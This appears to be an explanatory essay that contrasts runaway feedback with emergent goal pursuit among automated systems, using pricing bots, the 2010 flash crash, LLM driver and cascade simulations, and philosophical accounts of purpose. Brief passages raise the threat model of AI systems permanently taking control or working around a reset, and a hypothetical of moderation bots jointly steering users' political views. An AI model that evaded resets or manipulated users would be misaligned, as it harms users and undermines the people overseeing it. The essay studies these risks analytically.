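# Runaway feedback and emergent goal pursuit in interacting automated systems

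## Feedback loops, stable states and goals

In a feedback loop, a change in one thing alters a second thing, which then acts back on the first. Automated systems form such loops whenever each of them reacts to what the others do. Programs that trade shares, programs that set prices and software agents that exchange messages all do this. The loop can then push a price or a stream of orders to a point that none of the programs was built to reach. Often this is runaway feedback, in which each reaction enlarges the next until something breaks or somebody intervenes. A group of systems might also behave as though it were pursuing a goal, so that when people block one way to an outcome, the outcome comes about another way. This is called emergent goal pursuit because the goal belongs to the group and not to any single system in it.

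*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of risks from interacting AI systems, lists runaway feedback and emergent goal pursuit as separate risk factors. It places feedback loops under "destabilising dynamics", with the 2010 stock-market "flash crash" as the best-known case. It places groups that acquire abilities or goals their members lack under "emergent agency". The two are easy to confuse because both can lead to a result that no person chose. A harmless episode from 2011, mentioned in a footnote to the paper, is simple enough to show most of the difference with basic arithmetic.

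### The book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the lab of Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at Berkeley, looked on Amazon for Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones, from $1,730,045.91. The next day, Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million, and by that evening the more expensive one had reached $3,536,675.57.

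The two sellers, bordeebook and profnath, used pricing bots that responded to each other's prices. Once a day, profnath's bot set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's bot set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Eisen could only guess why. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller. He suspected that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one from someone else if an order came in, so it asked about 27 percent more and relied on its long record of good ratings to attract a buyer. Both rules are understandable. In *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, the bookseller Dan Gregory (2011) describes automatic underpricing and overpricing as ordinary shortcuts for sellers who know little about the books they sell.

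The trouble lies in the product of the two numbers:

1.270589 × 0.9983 ≈ 1.268

Each full round, in which each bot moves once, multiplies the price by about 1.268. Engineers call the factor by which one trip round a loop multiplies a disturbance the gain. A price that starts at $100 reaches about $1,080 after ten rounds and $11,600 after twenty. It passes $23 million after 52 rounds, which take between seven and eight weeks at one round a day.

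The highest recorded price was $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 shipping, on April 18, 2011. Applying this gain eight times to the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen had seen earlier gives a price within a hundred dollars of that peak, so the two multipliers account for almost all of the increase.

This is positive feedback, in which a change causes further change in the same direction. A rise in bordeebook's price raised profnath's, which raised bordeebook's again. Prices rose even though profnath's bot always undercut its rival, because the product of the two bots' pricing factors was greater than 1. Eisen identified this condition and doubted that he had found the only case. The spiral also depended on the bots lacking what he called a "built-in sanity check", a rule that stops a bot from setting an absurd price.

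Feedback between automated systems can also be fast. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) repeats a report that by 2018 the average price on Amazon changed every ten minutes. At one round every ten minutes, 52 rounds take less than nine hours.

### What happens when the numbers change

Changing one setting in one bot would have made the prices fall instead of explode. If profnath had wanted a quick sale and priced at 0.75 times bordeebook's price, the gain would have been 1.270589 × 0.75, or about 0.953. The feedback would still have been positive, since a rise in one seller's price would still have raised the other's, but each round would have cut prices by about 5%. A price of $100 would have fallen to about $8 after 52 rounds and kept falling toward zero.

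A real seller would not price a book at zero, so we assume that bordeebook's bot adds $4 to cover its costs. Its next price is then 0.953 times its current price, plus $4. Only one price stays the same under this rule, and it equals the constant ($4) divided by one minus the gain (0.953).

4 ÷ (1 − 0.953) ≈ 85

(The unrounded gain, 0.95294, gives $85.00.) At that point bordeebook's price is $85 and profnath's is $63.75, and neither bot changes its price again. If something moves bordeebook's price away from $85, it gradually returns, falling from $100 or rising from $10.

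A state like this is an attractor, a state or cycle that a system moves toward from many starting points. Those starting points make up the attractor's basin of attraction. The Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021) gives the example of a swinging pendulum, which comes to rest at its lowest point wherever it starts. In the modified book market, the basin likewise includes every possible price.

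Basins can have edges. If the bots use the original multipliers, with their gain of 1.268, but bordeebook's bot also subtracts a $4 discount, there is again one price that the rule leaves unchanged, about $14.90. Nearby prices now move away from it: a price of $15 starts to climb, and a price of $14 falls toward zero. With a ceiling of $200, every price that starts above $14.90 ends at $200 and stays there. A runaway loop that runs into a limit therefore also produces a stable state, and a visitor who arrived late and saw both bots at $200 might well suppose that the sellers had been aiming for that price.

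In negative feedback, a change causes a correction in the opposite direction. Suppose bordeebook's owner thinks $85 is a fair price and programs the bot to set its price 50 cents below $85 for every dollar that profnath's last price was above $85, and 50 cents above $85 for every dollar it was below. Profnath's bot copies bordeebook's price. If profnath starts at $95, bordeebook's next prices are $80, $87.50 and $83.75, which get closer to $85 while alternating below and above it.

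The swings come from delay. Each correction responds to a price that the other bot is about to change, so it overshoots. Only a price of $85 would satisfy both rules at the same moment. If each correction is a full dollar for each dollar, the price jumps between $95 and $75 forever. If it is $1.20, the swings widen every round, so negative feedback can also destabilize a system if it is strong and late. The table follows a $10 disturbance through five rounds of each loop, with a minus sign on the gain where the feedback is negative.

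| Gain per round | Feedback | The $10 disturbance after five rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.268 | positive | +$32.83 | grows without limit |
| 0.953 | positive | +$7.86 | dies out |
| −0.5 | negative | −$0.31 | dies out, swinging from side to side |
| −1 | negative | −$10.00 | swings forever between two values |
| −1.2 | negative | −$24.88 | swings ever wider |

The absolute value of the gain determines whether a disturbance grows, while the gain's sign determines whether the price moves steadily in one direction or swings back and forth.

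An attractor can be a cycle as well as a single price. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), an experiment in which people design a pricing algorithm, offers participants a ready-made rule that undercuts the other player until no further cut is possible and then resets to the maximum price. Two bots using this rule lower the price step by step, return to the maximum and repeat the cycle, which is as stable as the $85 price was.

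In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Hammond and colleagues, like many writers on dynamics, also use the word for any resting point of a system. The book market's resting point is an equilibrium only in this second sense. Bordeebook's price rests at $85 and profnath's at $63.75. If buyers take the cheaper copy, and one of them would pay $80, profnath could raise its price to $80, still make the sale and earn $16.25 more. The prices stay where they are only because the bots follow fixed rules that don't include searching for a better price.

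A game may also have an equilibrium that the players' learning does not reach. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. A single Q-learning program settles on the best policy under modest conditions, but several learning against one another can cycle and never settle.

### What makes an outcome a goal

None of these stable states involves a goal. William James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, completed in 1890, illustrated the difference by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly to a magnet, but if someone covers its poles with a card, they stay pressed against the card and never go round the edge. Romeo, finding a wall between himself and Juliet, climbs it or looks for another way. He has a fixed end and can change his path to reach it, while the filings follow a fixed path that leads to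 the magnet only by luck.

Goal pursuit, in this sense, is behavior that reaches the same outcome by different means when the usual route is blocked. An observer can recognize this behavior without first deciding whether anything is conscious. James treated it as the mark of a mind, but his own examples show that the behavior alone does not establish that a mind is present. A frog without its head will wipe acid off its right knee with its right foot, and if the experimenter has cut that foot off, the frog will often use the left. James reports that some physiologists saw purpose in this, and leaves open whether they were right.

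Even a device as simple as a thermostat comes close to having a goal. It switches the heating on when the room falls below, say, 20 degrees and off when the room is warm enough, which is negative feedback around a set temperature. If someone opens a window, the heating runs longer. But heating is the thermostat's only means of warming the room, and if the boiler breaks, it keeps sending the same signal while the room gets cold. A chess program can change its approach. If its opponent defends against an attack on one side of the board, it can attack on the other, or win a pawn and head for the endgame. Winning is its goal because it beats weaker players almost every time, even though its moves depend heavily on theirs.

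The difference between settling into a stable state and pursuing a goal is one of degree. *The ground of optimization*, an essay on what it means for a physical system to optimize, illustrates this with a ball in a valley. The ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and does so again after a push, so the bottom is an attractor. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball, but a capable robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over. The essay counts both the ball alone and the ball with the robot as "optimizing systems", because both move from a wide basin toward a small set of end states despite disturbances. The system with the robot copes with many more kinds of disturbance. The essay reserves "goal-directed agent" for a narrower class that includes the robot but not, for instance, a tree growing to its full height.

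That is a good reason not to read a goal into every attractor. *Defining optimization* gives another, which is that one can claim of any course of events that the system was optimizing for its exact outcome. The claim is empty unless it also predicts what would have happened if things had gone differently.

The two bots pricing the book were not pursuing its peak price of $23,698,655.93. If they had been, they would have stopped there, and from $30 million they would have come back down, but nothing in their multipliers would make them do either. The climb ended at that figure because somebody noticed the next day. On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's bot applied the same rule that had driven the climb, which lowered its own price to $134.97 in one step and without resistance.

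*Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the price had risen again to $237.19 by April 23. A loop with a gain above 1 climbs from wherever someone restarts it, so the rise doesn't show that the bots were making a second attempt at a high price. (Starting from $134.97, the old multipliers give $171, $217 and $275, so one of the rules had probably changed.) A few days later, The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) found bordeebook asking $956.98 for a used copy and profnath no longer competing. Removing one bot had broken the loop, and the price did not return to $23 million by another route.

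Each seller wanted to sell a book at a profit, which the price spiral did not help them do, but the pair of bots had no goal as a unit. Hammond and colleagues propose ascribing a goal to a group when doing so helps to predict what the group will do. For example, assuming that a termite colony is trying to build a mound helps to predict much of its behavior, though it makes little sense to say the same of a single termite. A group is a collective agent if an observer can predict its joint behavior well by treating it as a single agent with a goal. The pair of bots does not qualify, because an observer can predict their prices almost to the dollar from two multipliers, while assuming that they want $23 million leads to consistently wrong predictions.

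It is much less clear how often groups of AI systems qualify as collective agents. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues cited a swarm of simple, termite-inspired robots that builds large structures without central coordination, but they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those that run on language models. They called the whole subject speculative.

How do runaway loops and goal pursuit differ in systems less transparent than two bots with one multiplier each, where observers can't tell from the rules which one they are seeing? Can a runaway loop turn into goal pursuit, for instance because its agents learn or because some loops outlast others? And which of the two does the argument for AI catastrophe require? That argument holds that advanced AI could kill people on a vast scale or permanently take control from humans. The answer matters because a danger that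 ends when somebody resets a price calls for different precautions from a system that finds a way around the reset.

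## Runaway cascades as faults without a purpose

Many people who study crashes and spirals see them as faults in the way a system's parts are connected. On this view a cascade, a chain in which each agent's reaction triggers the next agent's, has no aim, and the loop is enough to explain what happened. To prevent another cascade, they would find the loop, work out why its gain rose above 1 and bring it back down. Engineers call this damping, and it can be done by slowing the agents' reactions, weakening them or adding a correction that pushes the other way.

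Market regulators tend to reason like this, as do engineers who model a population of agents with the same kind of equations they use for a vibrating bridge. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the idea its best-known general form in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that certain accidents result more from a system's structure than from a bad part or a careless operator. The systems at risk have "interactive complexity", so small failures in separate parts can combine in ways nobody foresaw. They also have "tight coupling", so one step follows the next too fast for anyone to intervene. Perrow called these accidents normal because he thought they were inevitable, even if rare. He was more pessimistic than most regulators about preventing them, because a new safety device is one more part that can interact with the others. He thought some technologies, including nuclear power, should be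 abandoned.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

By the afternoon of May 6, 2010, bad economic news from Europe had pushed the main US share indices down more than 4%. They then fell another 5 to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Hammond and colleagues put the temporary loss at about $1 trillion. In September 2010 the staffs of two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their explanation in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

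The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At about 2:32 p.m. a fund manager began selling 75,000 of these contracts to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the firm as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, valued the contracts at over $4 billion in *Crash Cart* (2010). According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm could have sold them as a block or had a person manage the sale. Instead it used a program that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

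A rule like this normally keeps a big sale unobtrusive by selling more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet. It relies on a busy market having plenty of buyers who will keep what they buy. That afternoon, many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold very little at any one time. They soon wanted to sell what they had bought, and with few long-term buyers around, they sold largely to one another. The regulators called this "hot potato" trading. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

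At this point the trading formed a feedback loop, because every time the same contract changed hands it counted as new volume, and more volume made the program sell faster. As a simplified example, suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times in the following minute, counting the first sale. An extra 100 contracts of volume then make the program sell 9 more, and those 9 produce 9*n* contracts of new volume, so the loop's gain is 0.09*n*. If each contract changes hands five times, the gain is 0.45, and volume settles at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 times what it would have been without the program. If each changes hands twelve times, the gain is 1.08, and volume grows every minute until the program has nothing left to sell.

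In the real market, worried investors were selling too, but volume did climb as prices fell. The table uses five-minute totals from CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, and adds the selling rate that a 9% rule implies.

| Five minutes starting at (Eastern time) | E-mini contracts traded | 9% of that volume, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 p.m. | 73,880 | 1,330 |
| 2:35 p.m. | 161,723 | 2,911 |
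| 2:40 p.m. | 247,653 | 4,458 |
| 2:45 p.m. | 276,094 | 4,970 |
| 2:50 p.m. | 205,188 | 3,693 |
| 2:55 p.m. | 112,800 | 2,030 |

Within fifteen minutes the rule required sales almost four times as fast, while the number of real buyers kept shrinking. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-mini's price fell about 3%. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences for the same thing in two places, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, and a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 also fell about 3%. Their trading is negative feedback on the gap between the two prices, and closing that gap spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market.

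By 2:45 the E-mini had almost no liquidity, which is the capacity of a market to absorb orders without a big change in price. CME Group told regulators that the price dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second after several participants sold a total of only 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points. Trading then paused automatically for five seconds, and when it resumed the price rose by more than 40 points. In the stock market, many automated traders had shut down their programs. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, according to the summary of *Market Event Findings* reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

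Nobody seems to have wanted this result, except possibly Navinder Sarao, a London trader who was placing deceptive orders that day. The fund manager wanted a decent price for its contracts, but its own program helped drive the price down. The high-frequency traders wanted to avoid holding anything for long. Firms that switched off their programs were trying not to lose money, but by leaving they made prices worse for everyone who stayed. Chilton concluded that "there was no one culprit".

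In a survey from June 2010, over 80% of US retail financial advisers mainly blamed the May 6 crash on an "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading". Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues cite the survey in *The Flash Crash* and check that belief against the exchange's records of individual trades. They found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded the same way that day as on the three days before. Hammond and colleagues add that these traders still made the crash worse by exploiting temporary imbalances.

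The finding about the earlier days is probably the best evidence for the view that cascades are faults in how systems are coupled. The same programs followed the same rules on May 5 without a crash. A day later, a seller whose pace was tied to trading volume joined a volatile market, and those rules became part of a crash. The book bots are a close analogy, since a small change in one multiplier determined whether their prices settled or grew exponentially.

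The remedy also fits a fault without a purpose, since a line of code that made the program stop selling after a 2% fall would have broken the feedback loop. It is less certain that this would have prevented the crash, because the 75,000 contracts were only about 1.3% of the E-minis traded that day and many other people were selling. Within two weeks, the SEC was working with exchanges on limits that would pause trading in any single stock whose price moved too far, rather than relying on individual firms to write better rules.

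### A fault inside one firm

Automated trading can lose large sums without a runaway loop. On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital installed new trading software on its servers but missed one, where an instruction meant for the new software triggered old code. That code no longer tracked how much of an order it had filled, so it kept sending orders, and Knight lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Other firms took the opposite side of these trades, but the server would have kept sending orders however they reacted. The system lacked a piece of negative feedback, the count used to stop a program once an order is filled. Like the flash crash, the episode had no purpose, but changing how firms react to one another would not have fixed it.

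### Two kinds of risk or two descriptions

Hammond and colleagues apply the engineers' way of thinking to AI by describing a group of agents as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how certain quantities change over time. The equations track the agents' actions and the state of their surroundings, as well as their strategies if the agents learn. "Destabilising dynamics" covers the ways such a system can go wrong, including feedback loops, cycles, chaos and phase transitions, in which a small change in conditions abruptly alters how the whole system behaves. The remedies they propose are forms of damping. Regulators could force agents to pause or return to earlier strategies when some quantity crosses a threshold, or limit how often agents learn and how many interact.

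They use the heading "emergent agency" for abilities and goals that only the group has. Their hypothetical example is a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot is built only to raise engagement or filter out unpopular content, but together the bots push users' political opinions steadily in one direction. In this case a regulator would have to know what outcome the group tends to bring about, and might not be able to learn that from a list of its feedback loops.

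I don't think the separation shows that cascades have nothing to do with goals, and Hammond and colleagues don't claim that it does.

They say that the risk factors for runaway feedback and emergent goal pursuit may overlap, and they expect the tools for monitoring collective agents to be largely the same as those for monitoring the dynamics of large networks. A thermostat in a room is also a dynamical system, and equations can describe it completely without mentioning a goal. A system with a goal would also have such equations, so they don't show that a system has no goal.

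### A traffic jam among careful drivers

The flash crash involved simple programs. Agents that run on language models might do better, since they can consider the consequences of their actions. Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, tested this in a simulated version of a 2008 experiment. Japanese researchers had asked 22 people to drive round a 230-meter circular track at about 30 km/h, and stop-and-go waves formed although nothing blocked the road.

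Qi and Guan replaced the people with 22 copies of a language model, GLM-4-Flash. Every half second, each copy received its car's speed, the distance to the car in front, the difference between the two cars' speeds and a five-second history of these figures. It then wrote out its reasoning and chose a change in speed. Its instructions were to drive steadily at around 30 km/h and never hit the car ahead, and separate, ordinary code braked if a collision threatened.

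When standard driving equations controlled all the cars, traffic flowed smoothly at 7.81 meters per second (28 km/h), and speeds varied by less than 0.001. With language models in control, the average dropped to 5.44 meters per second and the standard deviation of speed rose to 2.12. The jam grew from small differences in the models' choices. Ten seconds into one run, three drivers had almost the same gap and approach speed, but two slowed by 0.1 meters per second and the third sped up by 0.5. Such opposite choices in similar conditions occurred in 107 of that run's 600 decision rounds. They shrank the gaps between cars until one had to brake hard, which made the car behind it brake, and the braking spread backward around the ring.

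Traffic jammed more easily when the track was more crowded. With ten cars, traffic kept flowing even when language models drove them all. With 14 cars, a jam formed once language models drove about 79% of them. The threshold fell to 50% with 18 cars and to 23%, or five cars, with 22. In eleven runs at that last threshold, six jammed and five flowed freely, with no intermediate outcomes. The system had two attractors, and which one a run reached depended on chance.

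Qi and Guan believe they have found a new kind of instability. They gave ordinary simulated drivers random jolts, different driving settings and delayed reactions, and also tried another standard driving model, but speeds never varied by more than 0.37 meters per second on average. Lowering the language model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are, from 0.6 to 0.1 made little difference. These controls show that standard drivers don't jam at these settings, but they don't show, as the paper claims, that the language models jammed for an unfamiliar reason. Qi and Guan calculate that in free-flowing traffic a standard driver passes on only about 18% of a disturbance to the car behind, but they have no matching figure for the language models. If the language models overreact to the car in front, the instability is an ordinary feedback loop with too much gain.

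Either explanation fits the view that cascades are faults, since the jam served no driver's purpose. The drivers reasoned about safety before every decision, but this didn't prevent the jam because no driver could see or control how its small corrections would add up. Qi and Guan conclude that designers must enforce stability in the physical control of the cars. One possible design lets the language model adjust a standard controller's settings, so that the controller smooths out changes in the model's decisions, but they have not tested it on the ring. All their results come from one model given instructions in Chinese, and the drivers could not talk to each other.

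### Predicting a cascade from its members

If a cascade consists only of its members' reactions and connections, measuring those should be enough to predict it. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tried this with 1,000 language-model agents on simulated social networks. A few agents start by sharing a political post. Each of the others receives the number of accounts it follows that have shared the post, and answers yes or no to sharing it. An agent that answers no is asked again if more of those accounts share it.

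Before predicting anything, Baumann and Starnini measured how a single agent responds. They asked the model 200 times for each combination of *m* sharing contacts out of *k*, for values of *k* up to 155, which took about two million queries per post. The share of yes answers gives a probability, *f*(*m*, *k*). An agent that has seen its contacts share one after another has had several chances to say yes, so the probability that it has shared by then is

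1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*))

For example, if the probabilities at the first two chances are 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. With these values, an existing theory of cascades closely reproduced the full simulations, including the number of initial sharers needed to tip a network. Two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

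The prediction worked only when the measurements included how many contacts each agent had. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post followed with a probability of at most 0.01. When it saw 20 of 100 share, the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Averaging over these differences gave badly wrong forecasts. On networks with a few very well-connected agents, the predicted size of the cascade was off by an average of 17 to 38% of the population. Errors were largest near the tipping point because, as in the flash crash, a small change in the agents' responses grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − gain), which becomes very large as the gain approaches 1.

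This supports the fault view in one respect. The agents' separate responses account for a post's spread, so there is no need to suppose that the network wants it to spread. But as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge, this result is partly built into the study's design. Their agents have no memory and respond only to the post and two numbers, so a complete record of those responses ought to predict what they do together. The study also covers only one model, one prompt and four posts.

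More fundamentally, a predictable system can still pursue a goal. A chess program's moves follow from its code, and someone who runs a copy can predict every one of them, yet the program still finds another way to win when its opponent blocks an attack. The relevant test is what a system does when its usual route is blocked. Baumann and Starnini's agents had no chance to show this, because they could not undo a decision to share and had no information about how far the post had spread. If somebody removed the best-connected agents, the measured responses could predict how much smaller the cascade would be, but no agent would seek a new audience. Agents that remember earlier attempts and can see the overall result might seek one, and their behavior could be just as predictable.

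## Purpose as a form of feedback

Some scientists and philosophers regard pursuing a goal as a form of feedback. For them, the important distinction is between loops that correct errors and loops that amplify changes. They would judge whether two pricing bots have a purpose by how the bots react to each other and to outside disturbances, without asking whether they have minds.

The founding text of this view is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow, who wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific term again. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The essay became central to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in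 animals and machines.

### Classifying behavior from the outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues considered only an object's inputs and outputs, so that one classification would cover both machines and animals. The classification amounts to four questions.

| Question | Example of yes | Example of no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for its behavior? | A running cat | A thrown stone |
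| Can an observer interpret the behavior as directed at a goal? | A target-seeking torpedo | A clock |
| Do signals from the goal correct the behavior on the way? | The same torpedo | A snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object aim at where the goal will be? | A cat chasing a mouse | An amoeba following a source |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock's hands move in an orderly way, but not toward any final condition. A gun can serve somebody's purpose, but its owner can also fire it at random. A homing torpedo is different because seeking a target is part of how it works.

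Purpose in this sense requires negative feedback, in which an object's distance from its goal controls what it does next. The two bots that drove a book's price above $23 million did not meet this condition, because neither measured how far the price was from a target.

The modified bots are a harder case, because two versions of them came to rest at the same price of $85, one with positive feedback (a gain of 0.953) and the other with negative feedback (a gain of −0.5). A single push dies out in both markets. Suppose instead that a new fee adds $10 to bordeebook's price in every round. A loop multiplies a lasting push by 1 ÷ (1 − gain), which gives:

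- With positive feedback, 1 ÷ (1 − 0.953) ≈ 21, and the price settles at $297.50.
- With negative feedback, 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67, and the price settles at about $91.67.

The bots with negative feedback hold the price near $85 against a steady push, while the others magnify the push more than twentyfold. Both prices are attractors, but only the negative loop measures error against a standard of $85. This distinction is probably the second view's most useful contribution, because it separates two stable states that look identical until something pushes the price.

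Negative feedback doesn't guarantee that a system reaches its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that steers toward a moving light. If it overshoots badly, the stronger signal to turn back makes it overshoot further on the other side, and it misses the light by more with each swing. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum. Such a patient can sit still, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A growing oscillation can therefore come from a system that has a goal and is failing to reach it.

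The classification has a gap, however. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behavior may require negative feedback, yet they counted a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, although the strike is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it. The strike must then be purposeful because an observer may interpret it that way, and they admitted that "may interpret" is vague.

### Taylor's objections

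The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) criticized the paper's vague phrases in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. He pointed out that under the paper's definition, a motionless object "behaves" if things around it move. The paper also did not define "correlation", so he took the word in its ordinary sense of some mutual relation between two things. In that sense, a firework that lands on a shed has reached a correlation with the shed, and the definition gives no reason to deny that the shed was the firework's goal.

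In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object". They mainly argued that the same behavior deserves the same description, whatever produces it. *The Things We Do* quotes their example of a car that pursues a man, steered by either a human driver or mechanical controls. They saw no reason to call the pursuit purposeful in one case and not in the other.

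They also revised their classification to allow purposeful behavior in objects that supply no energy of their own, such as a compass needle. But a compass needle turns north because a magnetic force pulls it, much as gravity pulls a pendulum to its lowest point. If the needle has a purpose, it is hard to see how to exclude the pendulum, or the iron filings that William James contrasted with Romeo.

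Taylor answered by defining purposeful behavior as behavior that comes from a desire for something and a belief, perhaps an unconscious one, that the behavior will bring it about. He doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without implicitly relying on its makers' purposes. An observer who knew nothing about navies could say that a torpedo's goal is to reach a ship, to explode, or to use up its fuel.

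This objection is strong against inferring a goal from a system's final condition, since every system that stops has one. It is weaker against inferring a goal from feedback. The experimenter can use the $10 fee to find which price the second pair of bots maintains, without knowing what their owners wanted. But a single run is not enough, because the experimenter has to see what the system does when circumstances change.

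### Reaching the same end from different circumstances

Several philosophers and scientists therefore tried to define goals by how a system would behave across a range of circumstances. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff called this pattern "directive correlation". Suppose a heat-seeking missile is behind an aircraft, and the aircraft starts to turn. The turn affects where the aircraft will be five seconds later and, through the missile's sensor, where the missile will be. The missile hits only if the two positions match. A match after one particular turn may be luck, but if the positions would match after any turn of up to, say, 40 degrees, the missile's steering is directively correlated with the aircraft's path over that range.

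A thermostat also passes, since an open window both cools the room and, through the sensor, makes the heating run longer. A ball in a bowl fails because it has no separate response that must match its circumstances. Its position determines the slope beneath it, and the slope determines how it moves. A pendulum fails for the same reason, since its angle determines how it moves.

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the philosopher Richard Braithwaite emphasized plasticity, a system's ability to reach the same goal by different causal paths in different circumstances. This criterion is too broad on its own, because a ball released from different points on the edge of a bowl also meets it, taking a different path to the bottom each time. A system can reach an outcome from many starting points without being able to find another way there when something blocks its original path, and plasticity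 covers both abilities. The ball has only the first, while James's Romeo has both.

In his 1977 Dewey Lectures, Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with two other conditions. The first was persistence, meaning that when something disturbs the system, other changes within it compensate and keep it on course for the goal. The second was that the variables involved must be independent, meaning that any value of one could occur with any value of another, except for the constraints imposed by the system's organization.

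The independence condition is meant to exclude the ball and the pendulum. When wind pushes a hanging weight to one side, gravity pulls it back in what looks like compensation, but the strength of that pull depends on the displacement, and nobody can change one while holding the other fixed without altering the pendulum itself. In a heated room, someone who cuts the thermostat's wire can have a cold room with the boiler off or a hot room with it running, because the boiler responds to the temperature only through that wire. Likewise, the missile's fins and the aircraft's position are independent until the guidance system connects them.

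The two pairs of bots also differ in persistence, because only the pair with negative feedback offsets a price rise with a cut.

Nagel's conditions still depend on how the observer divides up the system. If a spring connects a ball to a post, a person can unhook the spring as easily as an electrician can cut a thermostat's wire, and the ball's distance from the post and the force on it can then vary separately. Yet few people would say that the spring gives the ball a goal. One could answer that the spring is part of the ball's physical situation and the thermostat is a controller, but that assumes the distinction the condition was meant to explain.

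### Absent goals and too many goals

Israel Scheffler raised a different problem in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). A cat may crouch in front of a mousehole when there is no mouse inside. Its behavior seems to have a goal, but if a goal is a relation to another object, the cat has nothing to be related to. The same is true of a missile launched into an empty sky.

Counting what a system would have done gives it a goal again, but it gives the system several goals and no way to tell which one it was pursuing. The missile would have hit an aircraft if one had been there, but it would also have hit a flare, and it might have flown toward the sun. All of these targets were equally absent, so their absence can't single one out as the goal. The cat would likewise have approached either a mouse or a bowl of cream.

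Larry Wright's solution, in *Teleological Explanations* (1976), was to look at the past. He proposed that a system does something for the sake of a goal if the behavior tends to bring the goal about and occurs because it has that tendency. Engineers gave the missile its steering because such steering brings missiles to aircraft, not because it also brings them to flares. The missile's goal is therefore to reach aircraft, even in an empty sky, and following a flare is a mistake. A thermostat has a goal for the same reason. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl has no goal, because it doesn't roll downhill on account of where the slope leads and would follow the same slope into a drain.

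A drawback of Wright's account is that behavior alone no longer shows whether a system has a goal. If lightning fused scrap metal into a working thermostat, it would keep a room at 20 degrees without having a goal. Wright's formula may also attribute goals to processes that merely sustain themselves. Christopher Boorse, criticizing Wright's parallel account of biological functions, imagined a cracked hose leaking poisonous gas, which knocks out the scientist who comes to repair it. The leak continues because it disables anyone who would stop it, but it seems absurd to say that the hose leaks in order to disable them.

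A process that nobody designed could persist in a group of automated systems in the same way as the leak in Boorse's hose. On Wright's account, stable joint behavior is not enough to give two firms' bots a joint goal. They could acquire one if, for example, learning programs kept certain responses because of the result those responses produced together. Boorse's example suggests that the result must do more than prevent anyone from interfering with the responses.

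### Loops that create what other loops preserve

Negative feedback explains how a system maintains a value, but not where the value came from. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees because somebody set the dial to 20. Even W. Ross Ashby's homeostat, which changed its own wiring until it became stable, worked within limits that Ashby had set.

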